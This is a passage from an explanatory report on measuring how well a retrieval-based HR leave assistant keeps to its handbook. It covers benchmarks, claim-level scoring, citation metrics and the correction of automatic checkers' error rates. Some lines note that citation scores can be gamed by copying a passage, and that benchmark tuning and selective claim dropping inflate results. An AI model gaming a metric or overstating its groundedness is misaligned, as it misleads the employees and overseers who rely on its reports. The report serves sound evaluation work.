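**Conflicts.** LIT-RAGBench also includes questions whose passages contradict each other, and it expects the model to decline or point out the contradiction. Many models followed one of the sources instead. Claude Sonnet 4 spotted every conflict, but there were only three, and a model that succeeds half the time would spot all three in one test out of eight. Declining is too cautious when the conflict is between two dated editions of a handbook, because the newer edition normally applies. The company should decide before the test how the assistant should handle conflicting documents, including those without dates.

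**Tables.** Models in LIT-RAGBench mostly handled simple tables but had trouble with merged cells. They did worst on tables that were too long for one passage. Itai and colleagues split these tables, repeated the header in each piece and shuffled the pieces among the other passages. Nearly all models then failed to find the right figure, and they often declined to answer even though the passages contained all the evidence. The leave test should therefore use tables as the company's own software splits them, which may look very different from the PDF that HR staff see.

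A model can also leave out notes that sit beside a table. One question asked for the prices of three meeting-room services, only one of which had extra pricing notes. The model gave the basic fee for all three and omitted the notes, the same mistake as quoting the five-day limit without the approval rule.

Testing on invented companies prevents a model from answering from memory, but it doesn't show whether the model would follow its memory or the document if the two disagreed. Altering the figures in a real document, as Abbas and colleagues did, tests this directly. The leave test needs some questions based on altered figures because a model may well have learned what a normal carry-over limit is.

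### How many questions

A score from a random sample has a margin of error, which shrinks as the sample grows. For a usual 95% interval, the number of questions needed is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

where p is the share of answers expected to pass and m is the margin. If the company expects about 90% of answers to be grounded and wants to know the figure to within 3 percentage points, it needs 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03², or about 385 questions. Halving the margin takes four times as many, about 1,540.

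The 385 questions give a margin of error of 3 points only for the whole sample. If 40 of them involve tables and the assistant gets 90% of those right, the margin for tables is about 9 points. This is another reason to add hard cases deliberately. Itai and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in LIT-RAGBench, where the scores for combining several documents are based on 12 questions, so a single answer changes them by about 8 points.

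The formula assumes that the questions are independent. The company learns little more from twenty rewordings of the carry-over question than from one, and 385 claims taken from 60 answers provide far less information than 385 separate questions. The margin of error accounts only for chance in sampling the questions, not for wrong gold labels or a new parental leave policy that changes what employees ask next month.

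### FACTS Grounding

Cheng and colleagues describe four tests, of which only FACTS Grounding covers long answers based on a supplied document. It has 1,719 examples, according to the LLM Stats page *FACTS Grounding*. The second version, from December 2025, keeps the same questions but uses new judges and a revised judging prompt.

Each example has a request written by a person, an instruction to answer only from a supplied document, and the document itself, which is up to 32,000 tokens (word pieces) long, or roughly 24,000 English words. The documents come from the web and cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. The requests are for summaries, rewrites or answers to questions, and their writers were told to avoid anything that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning.

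Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge each response, and the score is the average of their pass rates. A response fails if any claim that needs support lacks it. Since a model could satisfy that rule by writing almost nothing, the judges also fail responses that evade the request. For example, a response is evasive if it answers a request for the advantages and disadvantages of wind energy by saying only that it is renewable and clean "but it has some challenges too". Each judge disagreed with human raters on about a quarter of a test sample.

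The December 2025 results below include, for comparison, a FACTS test in which models answer factual questions from memory.

| Model | Grounding, % | From memory, % |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 ± 2.0 | 63.2 ± 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 ± 2.1 | 30.7 ± 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 ± 2.1 | 76.4 ± 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 ± 3.3 | 30.6 ± 2.0 |
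| o3 | 36.2 ± 2.2 | 57.1 ± 2.1 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 ± 3.0 | 20.5 ± 1.7 |

The published margins are about what the formula gives. For a score of 74.2% on 1,719 examples, the formula gives 2.1 points and the published margin is 2.0. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are too close to separate, but the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro is larger than chance would easily produce. Gemini 3 Pro scored much higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on memory but lower on grounding. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored well on grounding and poorly on memory, while o3 did the reverse, so a model's general knowledge is a bad guide to how well it keeps to a handbook.

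By March 2026 GPT-5.2 led the test with 76.17%, according to Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on benchmark results. That is 2 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's December score, a difference that could be due to chance.

Older scores are not comparable with these. LLM Stats lists 87.8% for a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which probably comes from the first version of the test, with its three older judges. If so, changing the judges and their instructions caused most of the 14-point drop to 74.2% on the same questions.

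### Results in system cards

Developers also publish results in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models. Most of these results don't measure whether a long answer keeps to a document. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has separate tests for factual hallucinations, false premises and "input hallucinations". Some of the prompts for input hallucinations refer to missing context, such as a file the user forgot to attach. On these prompts, Mythos Preview scored 93.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91.8%.

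This is similar to asking the leave assistant an unanswerable question, but probably easier, because a missing file is obvious, while a page on sick leave looks as though it might contain the carry-over rule.

OpenAI reported incorrect information in up to 5.8% of GPT-5.2's responses with web browsing and 10.9% without it. These rates measure accuracy, not grounding. Google's closest equivalent is FACTS Grounding, which its own researchers built.

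These numbers also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 appeared on September 22, five months after the card for Mythos Preview. A buyer should ask for grounding results for the exact version on offer and find out what the test counted as a failure.

### What a public score predicts

A large gap on a public test helps narrow the choice of model, provided the test resembles the job. The o4-mini model came last of the fifteen models in the December FACTS Grounding results. On the answerable questions in LIT-RAGBench, it had the highest average of all the models in Japanese, at 90%, and was close to the top in English. There were few questions, but luck can't explain a difference that large.

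LIT-RAGBench checks whether a short answer matches a reference, so an extra unsupported remark may not lower the score. FACTS Grounding tests long answers and fails any that contain even one such remark. LIT-RAGBench is the better guide if the leave assistant replies in a single sentence, while FACTS Grounding is better if the assistant writes a page summarising an employee's options.

Neither test predicts the percentage for the company's own documents. Every request in FACTS Grounding can be answered from its document, so the test never rewards a model for declining. It also supplies the document, so it doesn't test search. A model may have seen some of the web pages in training and could then write a supported answer from memory. GaRAGe is closer to the leave assistant in this respect, and its results suggest the company should expect lower scores. Sorodoc and colleagues found that models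 did worse on time-sensitive questions and when they had to rely on private sources with less information. The carry-over question is time-sensitive and relies on the handbook, which is private.

Published questions can also end up in training data, or developers may tune their models to them. Cheng and colleagues keep part of their questions private for this reason, and Kaggle, the site that hosts the leaderboard, runs all the evaluations itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes growing doubts about the reliability of benchmarks in general.

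The company's own test can go wrong in the same way. If the team adjusts the assistant's prompt until it passes all 385 questions, the score is no longer a reliable measure of how the assistant will do on new ones. The team should set aside perhaps half the questions and not test on them until it has finished making changes. With about 190 questions in reserve, the margin of error on a 90% score is a little over 4 points, so a company that wants a 3-point margin on the final test has to collect twice the original 385 questions at the start.

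## Splitting an answer into claims and scoring them

Once the company has its test questions, it has to score the assistant's answers. The handbook often supports only some of the statements in an answer of several sentences, and a single verdict on the whole answer doesn't show which ones are unsupported. Most methods therefore divide the answer into claims, check each one and combine the verdicts.

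### The procedure

Suppose an employee asks in December 2026 how many unused days they can carry into next year. The search finds two handbook rules: "Employees may carry over up to five unused days with their manager's written approval" and "Carried-over days expire on 31 March". The assistant answers: "Good question! You can carry over up to five unused days without asking your manager. They expire on 31 March. HR will send you a reminder in February."

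A person or a program can score this answer in six steps:

1. Select the sentences that can be checked. "Good question!" asserts nothing about leave, so it drops out.
2. Split the remaining sentences into claims. Here each sentence can stay whole.
3. Restore missing context. "They" becomes "days carried over from 2026", and "31 March" becomes "31 March 2027".
4. Find the evidence for each claim. A test of grounding looks only at the passages the assistant received.
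5. Judge whether the evidence supports everything in the claim.
6. Combine the verdicts into a score.

| Claim, with restored context in brackets | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Employees can carry over up to five unused days [from 2026 into 2027] without asking their manager | Carry-over rule | Unsupported |
| [Days carried over from 2026] expire on 31 March [2027] | Expiry rule | Supported |
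| HR will send [employees] a reminder in February [2027] | None | Unsupported |

One claim in three is supported, so the answer scores 33%.

A different program might split the first claim into three: employees can carry over unused days, the maximum is five, and employees don't need to ask their manager. The handbook supports the first two, so the answer now scores three out of five, or 60%. If the program leaves out the claim about the manager, the score rises to three out of four, or 75%, even though the original sentence was false and an employee who believed it would lose the days. Scores are therefore comparable only if the same method split the answers.

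### FActScore and the supported share

Many later methods build on FActScore. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three commercial systems to write biographies of 183 people and checked the results against Wikipedia. They used units smaller than a sentence because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Annotators corrected a list of short facts that a language model had drafted, and a second group judged each fact. The score for one answer is

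supported share = supported claims / all claims

and a system's score is the average over the answers it gave. ChatGPT scored 58.3%. Perplexity, which searched the web, scored 71.5%, and its citations were no guide to which sentences to trust: 36.0% of its supported sentences had one, and so did 37.6% of its unsupported sentences. These are 2023 systems, so the method matters more today than the percentages.

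The formula assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute, that every claim matters equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. The last assumption fails for a leave collection with two editions of the handbook. Equal weights are also hard to defend here, because an employee can lose five days over a wrong rule about approval, while a wrong statement about a reminder probably does no harm. The average also leaves out questions the system declined to answer, which made up 14% of the questions for ChatGPT. Min and colleagues recommend publishing that share and the number of facts per answer next to the score.

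Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the human score for each system. For two of the three systems, the variant that came closest judged individual facts less accurately than another variant did. Its overall score was still close because the number of facts it wrongly accepted roughly offset the number it wrongly rejected.

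### Failing an answer for one unsupported claim

The strict alternative, used in FACTS Grounding, passes an answer only if every claim in it is supported. Min and colleagues object that under such a rule, an answer with two-thirds of its facts right gets the same zero as one with a tenth right. The objection is reasonable when comparing models, but the strict rule may be better for an employee who acts on the answer, since they don't know which facts are wrong.

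The two scores move apart as answers get longer. If each claim is supported with probability p, independently of the others, an answer with n claims is fully supported with probability pⁿ. For p = 98%:

| Claims in the answer | Chance that all are supported |
|---:|---:|
| 5 | 90% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 40 | 45% |

A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise 98% groundedness for an assistant that includes an unsupported claim in a third of its 20-claim answers. For 95% of those answers to be fully supported, each claim would need about a 99.7% chance of being supported.

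Real errors are not independent. Min and colleagues found that later parts of a biography were less accurate, and they think this is partly because early mistakes lead to more. Suppose 100 answers contain 20 claims each, and 40 of the 2,000 claims are unsupported. If the errors fall at random, about 33 answers contain at least one. If all 40 are in four answers, the other 96 are fully supported. In both cases, 98% of claims are supported, so the company should calculate both the share of supported claims and the share of fully supported answers from its own data.

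### Citation recall and citation precision

The supported share ignores which source the assistant cited. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced a benchmark called ALCE that measures this with two scores:

citation recall = sentences fully supported by their own citations / all sentences

citation precision = useful citations on fully supported sentences / all citations

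For recall, the checker reads all of a sentence's cited passages together and judges whether they support it. A sentence without a citation counts as unsupported. For precision, a citation counts as useless if its passage doesn't support the sentence on its own and the other cited passages support the sentence without it.

Suppose the assistant writes "You can carry over up to five days with written approval, and they expire on 31 March", citing the carry-over rule, the expiry rule and a page on sick leave. Together, the three passages support the sentence. Both rules count as useful citations because removing either one would leave the sentence without full support. The sick leave page doesn't count because removing it makes no difference. If the assistant then promises a reminder in a second sentence and cites only the sick leave page, which doesn't support it, one of the two sentences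 is supported and two of the four citations are useful, so citation recall and citation precision are both 50%.

The precision rule unfairly penalizes citations to sources that confirm only part of a sentence. If one handbook page supports the whole sentence and an FAQ page confirms just the five-day limit, the rule counts the FAQ citation as useless, although a reader might well want it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

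On questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, about half of the answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 were not fully supported by their citations. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT included 40% of the correct short answers when it wrote from retrieved passages, and 38% when it wrote from memory and a search step added citations afterwards. Its citation recall was 74% with the first method and 27% with the second, a difference that measuring correctness alone would have hidden almost entirely.

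Citation scores are also easy to game. A system that copies the first passage it finds and cites it gets almost perfect recall and precision, whether or not the passage answers the question. Gao and colleagues therefore report correctness and fluency as well.

### Extracting better claims

FActScore evaluated biographies, where nearly every sentence states a checkable fact. Other answers contain advice, opinions and examples, and a program that treats them all as factual claims extracts some odd ones. SAFE, a 2024 method that adapted FActScore for other subjects, extracted "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". It also split one sentence about a museum on St Helena into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place", so that sentence counted four times.

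*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) changed the instructions to extract only verifiable claims about a single event or state, keeping the details of time, place and condition that each claim needs. The method uses neighbouring sentences to work out what words like "they" refer to. Human raters preferred its claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. It found more than two claims per sentence in text continuing non-fiction books and almost none in short stories, as it should.

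VeriScore checks claims against Google search results. When annotators checked claims by hand, they found that the results supported 55%, contradicted 3% and were inconclusive for the rest, often because no result mentioned one part of the claim. A company that reports unsupported claims as "false" is therefore overstating the finding, since most are only unconfirmed.

Keeping only clear, verifiable claims can leave a lot out. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) broke sentences from 396 Microsoft Copilot answers into small pieces of information and counted how many of the verifiable pieces each method captured. VeriScore captured 56% and their own method, Claimify, captured 88%. About 99% of the claims from both methods followed from the original text. Another method, DnD, captured 92%, but 11% of its claims did not follow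 from the text. Most of the scoring was automatic, using prompts that Metropolitansky and Larson wrote and spot-checked, and it covers one set of answers.

Claimify differs most in how it treats ambiguity. Before splitting a sentence, it checks whether readers would agree on what the sentence means. In "They will update the policy next year", the words "they", "the policy" and "next year" could all be unclear. If the question and the surrounding sentences settle the meaning, Claimify rewrites the sentence. It also puts anything it inferred in brackets, so a reviewer can see what it added. If the meaning stays unclear, it drops the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear.

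Dropping such sentences would inflate the leave assistant's score. An employee may still read "They need to approve it first", guess wrongly who "they" are, and act on it. The company should count the dropped sentences and report them separately.

How much context a claim needs depends on what the checker will find. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of John Smith, a guest on a podcast about electric vehicles, who supports government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" reads well by itself, but a search may find Smith opposing regulation in healthcare. They therefore test whether adding the missing context would change the verdict. By their full measure, which also counts some cases where the evidence is wrong but the verdict is not, about 81% of Claimify's claims were satisfactory, compared with 78% to 79% for the other methods, so restoring context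 seems to be hard for all of them.

### When splitting changes the verdict

The evidence is mixed on whether smaller claims are easier to judge. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no established criterion that guarantees a split preserves the truth of the original claim.

Splitting claims can make checking much less accurate. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) had small open models split claims into fixed slots for who, what, when, where, why and how, and find evidence for each slot. On a set of short claims about Wikipedia facts, one model's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 61.1%. A fragment can match evidence about the right person but the wrong event, or each fragment can match a different document even though no document supports the whole claim. Suppose the handbook also lets employees returning from parental leave carry over eight days. The answer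 "With your manager's approval, you can carry over eight days" then splits into one fragment about approval and one about eight days, and each matches a different rule.

Dey and Collomosse recovered part of this loss by checking the evidence again against the whole claim, which brought that model back to 78.7%. Across all the cases where splitting reduced accuracy, rechecking recovered about half of the loss. Rigid slots are probably worse than free splitting, so the 27.6-point drop is probably close to a worst case.

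Leaving long claims whole can also cause errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a checker that approved statements with several parts when the evidence covered only some of them. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting claims helped considerably when each part had its own matching evidence and reliable labels, but otherwise helped less or made results worse.

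The leave assistant's checker could therefore test both the fragments and the original sentence, and flag the sentence if either test fails. That would catch the missing words about the manager and the eight-day mix-up, but it would require more checking and probably produce more false alarms.

### Marking the unsupported words

A newer approach marks the unsupported words in the answer instead of listing its claims. In the example, it would highlight only "without asking your manager", which makes the sentence easier for an HR officer to correct.

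*SOPO* (2026), which trains a model to do this, gives the usual way of scoring it. Precision is the share of the marked text that a human also marked, and recall is the share of the human's marks that the program found. They combine as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the human marks the four words "without asking your manager" and the program marks seven, "five unused days without asking your manager". Word-level precision is 4/7, recall is 1 and F1 is 73%. If another careful human marked only "without", the same program output would score 25%. Low scores on this task partly reflect disagreement about where an error starts and ends.

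*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested such programs on 6,461 texts from nine test sets. A model trained on RAGTruth, a set of answers with unsupported words marked by hand, scored 0.87 on question answering from that same set but only 0.35 on biographies. GPT-5-mini, prompted without special training, scored 0.60 on the question answering and 0.53 on the biographies. The two models' overall scores, 0.52 and 0.50, are too close to show this difference, which matters to a buyer whose documents resemble neither set.

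Training still matters for small models. In a test on factual questions in *SIRIN* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model scored zero at marking text with instructions alone and 74.8% after training. GPT-5.4-mini reached 72.4% with instructions alone. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) extends trained detectors to code and the output of software tools, which would be useful if the leave assistant also reads balances from the payroll system.

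Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, avoid the boundary problem by having the model describe each error in a sentence, such as "The answer says no approval is needed, but the handbook requires it". A second model matches these descriptions to a human-checked list of errors. Four large models from 2024 averaged an F1 score of 0.60 when they looked for errors directly and 0.55 when they first split the text into facts. The best single result was 0.67.

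### Three kinds of checker

Whatever the unit, something has to decide whether the source supports it.

| Checker | How it works | Cost | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | Estimates the probability that one text implies another | Low | Long passages, evidence spread over several sentences, changed numbers |
| Small model trained for the task | Makes the same judgment after training on difficult examples of supported and unsupported claims | Low | Evidence spread over several documents, unfamiliar kinds of text, no explanation |
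| Prompted large model | Reads instructions, the source and the claim, and writes a verdict | Often 100 times higher or more | True claims that the source doesn't contain, verdicts that vary between runs |

Researchers usually train **entailment models** on pairs of short texts, such as "Five days may be carried over" and "Some leave may be carried over". ALCE uses one with 11 billion parameters. These models' results vary widely with the material. Ding and colleagues gave one such model pairs of answer sentences, one supported by its evidence and one not. It scored the supported sentence higher 90% of the time on a set of short claims but 53% of the time on a set of long answers, where guessing would give 50%. Answer length doesn't fully explain the drop, because the same model was the best of the eight scoring methods tested on another set of long answers.

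**Small trained models.** *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) trained a 770-million-parameter model on examples built to expose these weaknesses. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported the fact only when read together. It then wrote one document containing both sentences and another with one of them missing. For the leave rule, the two sentences might be "Team leaders approve carry-over" and "Priya is the team leader". Without the second, the document doesn't support "Priya can approve carry-over". To label both documents correctly, the model has to combine sentences and notice when one is missing.

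On a test of about 13,000 claims, MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 61.0% for an 11-billion-parameter entailment model like ALCE's. The test cost $0.24 with MiniCheck, $7.39 with the entailment model and $107 with GPT-4. Splitting each claim before scoring it doubled GPT-4's cost and raised its accuracy by only 0.3 points. These prices and models are from 2024, and even the best model made many mistakes. MiniCheck gives only a score for each claim, so an officer still has to find the unsupported part.

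**Prompted large models** handle unfamiliar material better than automatic scorers such as MiniCheck. On four sets of answers, Ding and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 ranked 73% to 92% of pairs correctly, compared with 58% to 88% for MiniCheck. The large model cost about 100 times as much as the automatic scorers, gave different results on repeated runs, and returned no usable score for 15% of the items.

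Cost also depends on how the company sends the claims. *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems* (Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that resends all the source passages with every extracted fact. For an answer with 20 claims and 3,000 words of passages, the model would read at least 60,000 words. Asking for all 20 verdicts in one request avoids most of that reading.

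The most worrying failure of large models is that their own knowledge can lead them to accept claims the source doesn't support. In the tests by Peisakhovsky and colleagues, the errors that models missed most often were true details that the source didn't contain. When annotators replaced these with similar but false details, the model caught 88% of them. If a page on sick leave gives no limit, a large model might therefore pass "The limit is five days" because five is believable, but flag "The limit is fifty days". A model that checks its own answer probably has this weakness both when writing and when checking.

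For a small internal assistant, it may be affordable to check every answer with a prompted large model. A busier service could run a small checker on every answer and send doubtful cases to a large model. In either case, the company needs to test the checker on its own labelled answers, because interpreting the checker's score depends on knowing its error rates on those answers.

### Measuring omissions

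All of these scores start from the claims in the answer, so none of them can detect a missing condition. "The limit is five days" has a supported share of 100%, and with the right citation it has perfect citation recall and precision. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that mentions she was queen, then ends with her exclusion from the succession and the humiliation of being declared illegitimate. Every fact in it is supported, but it omits how she came to the throne.

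VeriScore tries to penalise short answers by counting claims. It chooses a number K, the median number of claims in the answers that different models gave to similar questions, and calculates

recall = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1

It then combines this with the supported share using the F1 formula. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses this method, with GPT-5 checking the claims. If K is 5, an answer about leave with two supported claims and no others scores 0.57. Adding three true statements about sick leave raises the score to 1.0, whether or not the answer mentions the manager's approval, so the count can reward extra length that isn't useful.

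The list of required facts that HR writes for each test question measures omissions directly:

required-fact recall = required facts the answer states / all required facts

ALCE takes a similar approach to its long answers. A language model writes three key statements for each question, and an entailment model checks whether the answer implies each one. This reverses the direction of a grounding check by treating the answer as the source and each key statement as the claim.

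If HR adds the expiry date to the carry-over list, which already includes the limit and the approval rule, the answer "The limit is five days" states one of three required facts, so its recall is 33%. The company could also fail every answer that omits a required fact and report that failure rate separately from groundedness.

The list can also catch errors that a grounding check can't. HR writes it from the current rule, so the ten-day answer fails for not stating the five-day limit, even when the old handbook fully supports that answer. But if an employee asks a question HR didn't expect, there will be no list to check the answer against.

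## Testing the automatic checker and correcting its score

Different checkers can give very different scores to the same answers, so a vendor could truthfully advertise very different error rates for the same product. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five checkers on the same cited answers from systems that search and summarise research papers. The most lenient checker flagged about 3% of the citations as unsupported, and the strictest flagged 14% to 18%.

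They also tested each checker on 208 pairs of claims and passages from SciFact, a public set of scientific claims with human labels.

| Checker | Supported claims it passed (sensitivity) | Unsupported claims it flagged (specificity) |
|---|---:|---:|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained for the task | 90% | 54% |
| The checker built into OpenScholar, one of the systems | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 46% | 92% |
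| RAGAS, an open-source scoring tool | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa, an entailment model | 25% | 97% |

AttrScore-3B rarely rejects a sound citation, but it misses almost half of the unsupported ones. DeBERTa catches nearly all unsupported citations but also rejects most sound ones. Goo and colleagues think the unsupported rate rose from 3% to 18% mostly because the stricter checkers wrongly rejected sound citations. That is plausible, but nobody labelled those answers by hand, so the true rate is unknown. They also warn that showing a checker only the start of each cited passage raises the unsupported rate severalfold.

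Strictness can't be the whole explanation. If the checkers differed only in strictness, a strict one would flag everything a lenient one flagged, and then some more. Goo and colleagues compared three of the five on 300 cited sentences, and their percentages imply these counts:

| Pair of checkers | Flagged by the first | Flagged by the second | Flagged by both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o | 13 | 20 | 5 |
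| AttrScore-3B and DeBERTa | 13 | 53 | 9 |
| GPT-4o and DeBERTa | 20 | 53 | 11 |

DeBERTa flagged 53 citations but passed 9 of the 20 that GPT-4o flagged. To measure agreement on flags, Goo and colleagues double the number of citations that both checkers flagged and divide by the two checkers' total number of flags. For AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o this gives 2 × 5 / (13 + 20), or 0.30, and the three pairs of checkers range from 0.27 to 0.30. Agreement on which citations to pass, measured the same way, ranges from 0.90 to 0.96. If HR officers read only the answers that a checker flags, which answers they read depends largely on the choice of checker.

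### Cohen's kappa

AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o both passed 272 of the 300 citations and both flagged 5, so they agreed on 277, or 92%. That sounds excellent, but two checkers that each pass about 95% of citations at random would agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement that allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each checker passes and flags. Here it is (287/300 × 280/300) + (13/300 × 20/300), or 0.896. Kappa is therefore (0.923 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896), or about 0.26. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

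Kappa is hard to interpret when errors are rare. The leave assistant's checker has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. On the 200 labelled claims, of which 40 were ungrounded, it agreed with the gold labels 86% of the time and its kappa was 0.58. If the assistant improved until only 2% of its claims were ungrounded, the same checker would agree with the gold labels 90% of the time, but its kappa would fall to 0.18, because chance alone would produce almost all of that agreement. Kappa can even be negative when agreement is high. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which tests automatic extraction of legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a kappa of −0.11 for one set of ratings that matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point.

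*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that kappa is the wrong measure for choosing a checker anyway. Kappa measures whether two raters are consistent, while a company with gold labels wants to know how often the checker is right. The paper recommends Youden's J, which is

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

or balanced accuracy, which ranks checkers in the same order. Neither depends on how common errors are. J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that guesses or passes everything, and the leave checker's J is 0.6. It does give both kinds of mistake equal weight. A company that would rather read ten sound answers than miss one bad one should look at the two rates separately.

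Agreement on individual verdicts still matters, because similar averages can hide a lot of disagreement. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes an assistant similar to the leave assistant, which answers students' questions about university policy. On a scale from 0 to 2, human raters gave its answers an average of 1.63 for groundedness and GPT-5.4 gave 1.67, but kappa was only 0.40. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), two checkers rated 51% and 52% of the same 9,226 claims as supported, but disagreed on a quarter of them. Either checker might be good enough for tracking an average, but a team deciding which answers to fix would get a very different list from each.

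### Results from other people's data

Ding and colleagues tested whether a company could choose its checker from published results, which would save a lot of work. They measured how often eight automatic scoring methods ranked supported sentences above unsupported ones in four human-labelled sets of answers. None of the eight met their standard, which was to be statistically close to the best method on every set.

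The entailment model that fell from 90% on short claims to 53% on long answers was one of the eight. BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their words in context, rose from 69% on short claims to 91% on long answers. On a set of questions from experts, the best method reached only 62%.

Choosing the method with the best average didn't work either. When Ding and colleagues picked the winner on three sets and applied it to the fourth, it was on average 17 percentage points behind the best method for that set. Using the same erratic entailment model everywhere would have left a smaller gap. MiniCheck was the safest single choice, at about 4 points behind the best. The audit covers four sets in English and doesn't show that a bad checker would make a company rank two assistants in the wrong order.

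The figures from Goo and colleagues suggest that error rates vary even more than rankings do. DeBERTa passed 25% of the supported claims in SciFact. At that rate, it could have passed at most 25% of the 300 citations, but it passed 82%. Its sensitivity must have been far higher on those answers than on SciFact, so the SciFact figure can't be used to interpret its score there.

A checker can also misjudge unusual kinds of answer. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot on questions that the documents only partly answer, used RAGAS to score 20 responses that the author had labelled by hand. RAGAS gave every response less than full marks, including the five that the author judged clean, because it treated advice, simple arithmetic and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported. Its verdict matched the author's on the other 15, which did contain something unsupported. The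 answers used to test the leave assistant's checker should therefore include some that say the handbook doesn't cover the question.

The company therefore needs gold labels for its own assistant's answers, preferably written by people. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) takes its reference labels from six language models, but agreement between models may only mean that they make the same mistakes. Ding and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 as labelers on 160 items. The two models agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83) but much less with the human labels (about 0.47). On answers from AI search engines, the models agreed even more closely (0.90) and still differed from the people. People make errors too, but they don't share the checker's training.

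### How Google tested the FACTS judges

Cheng and colleagues tested candidate judges for the second version of FACTS Grounding on 320 answers with human labels. The rates they published imply that 252 answers were grounded and 68 were not. The table compares the two judges they chose with one judge from the first version of the test and a hypothetical judge that passes every answer.

| Judge | Grounded answers passed, of 252 | Ungrounded answers flagged, of 68 | Accuracy |
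|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 183 (73%) | 46 (68%) | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 (83%) | 33 (49%) | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, older prompt | 249 (99%) | 10 (15%) | 81% |
| Passes everything | 252 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 79% |

A checker that called every answer grounded would be more accurate than either of the chosen judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy of any candidate, but it missed 58 of the 68 ungrounded answers. Its leniency fits the earlier guess that a change of judges caused most of the drop in Gemini 2.5 Pro's score.

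Cheng and colleagues sensibly chose their judges by the average of two F1 scores, one for finding grounded answers and one for finding ungrounded ones, rather than by accuracy. The chosen judges scored about 65% on this measure, while a judge that passes everything would score 44%.

Both judges are still weak. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed more than half of the ungrounded answers. GPT-5 caught more of them, but it also flagged 69 grounded answers, so 60% of its flags were wrong. GPT-5 passed 64% of the 320 answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 77%. The benchmark averages its judges' scores, which would give these answers 70%, compared with the 79% people gave them.

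### Correcting the pass rate

If a company knows how often its checker makes each kind of mistake, it can estimate the true rate from the observed one. Lee and colleagues recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. A checker passes some claims correctly and some by mistake, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

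Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

and solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The leave checker passed 78% of the labelled claims. The formula gives (0.78 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.48 / 0.60 = 80%, which is the correct figure. If the pass rate later fell to 60%, the corrected rate would be 50%, a fall of 30 percentage points compared with 18 in the raw score.

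The denominator is Youden's J, and the correction becomes unstable when J is small. Suppose a FACTS judge passes 70% of a model's answers. If the judge has GPT-5's error rates, the corrected figure is (0.70 + 0.676 − 1) / (0.726 + 0.676 − 1), or about 93%. If it has Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rates, the corrected figure is (0.70 + 0.485 − 1) / (0.833 + 0.485 − 1), or about 58%.

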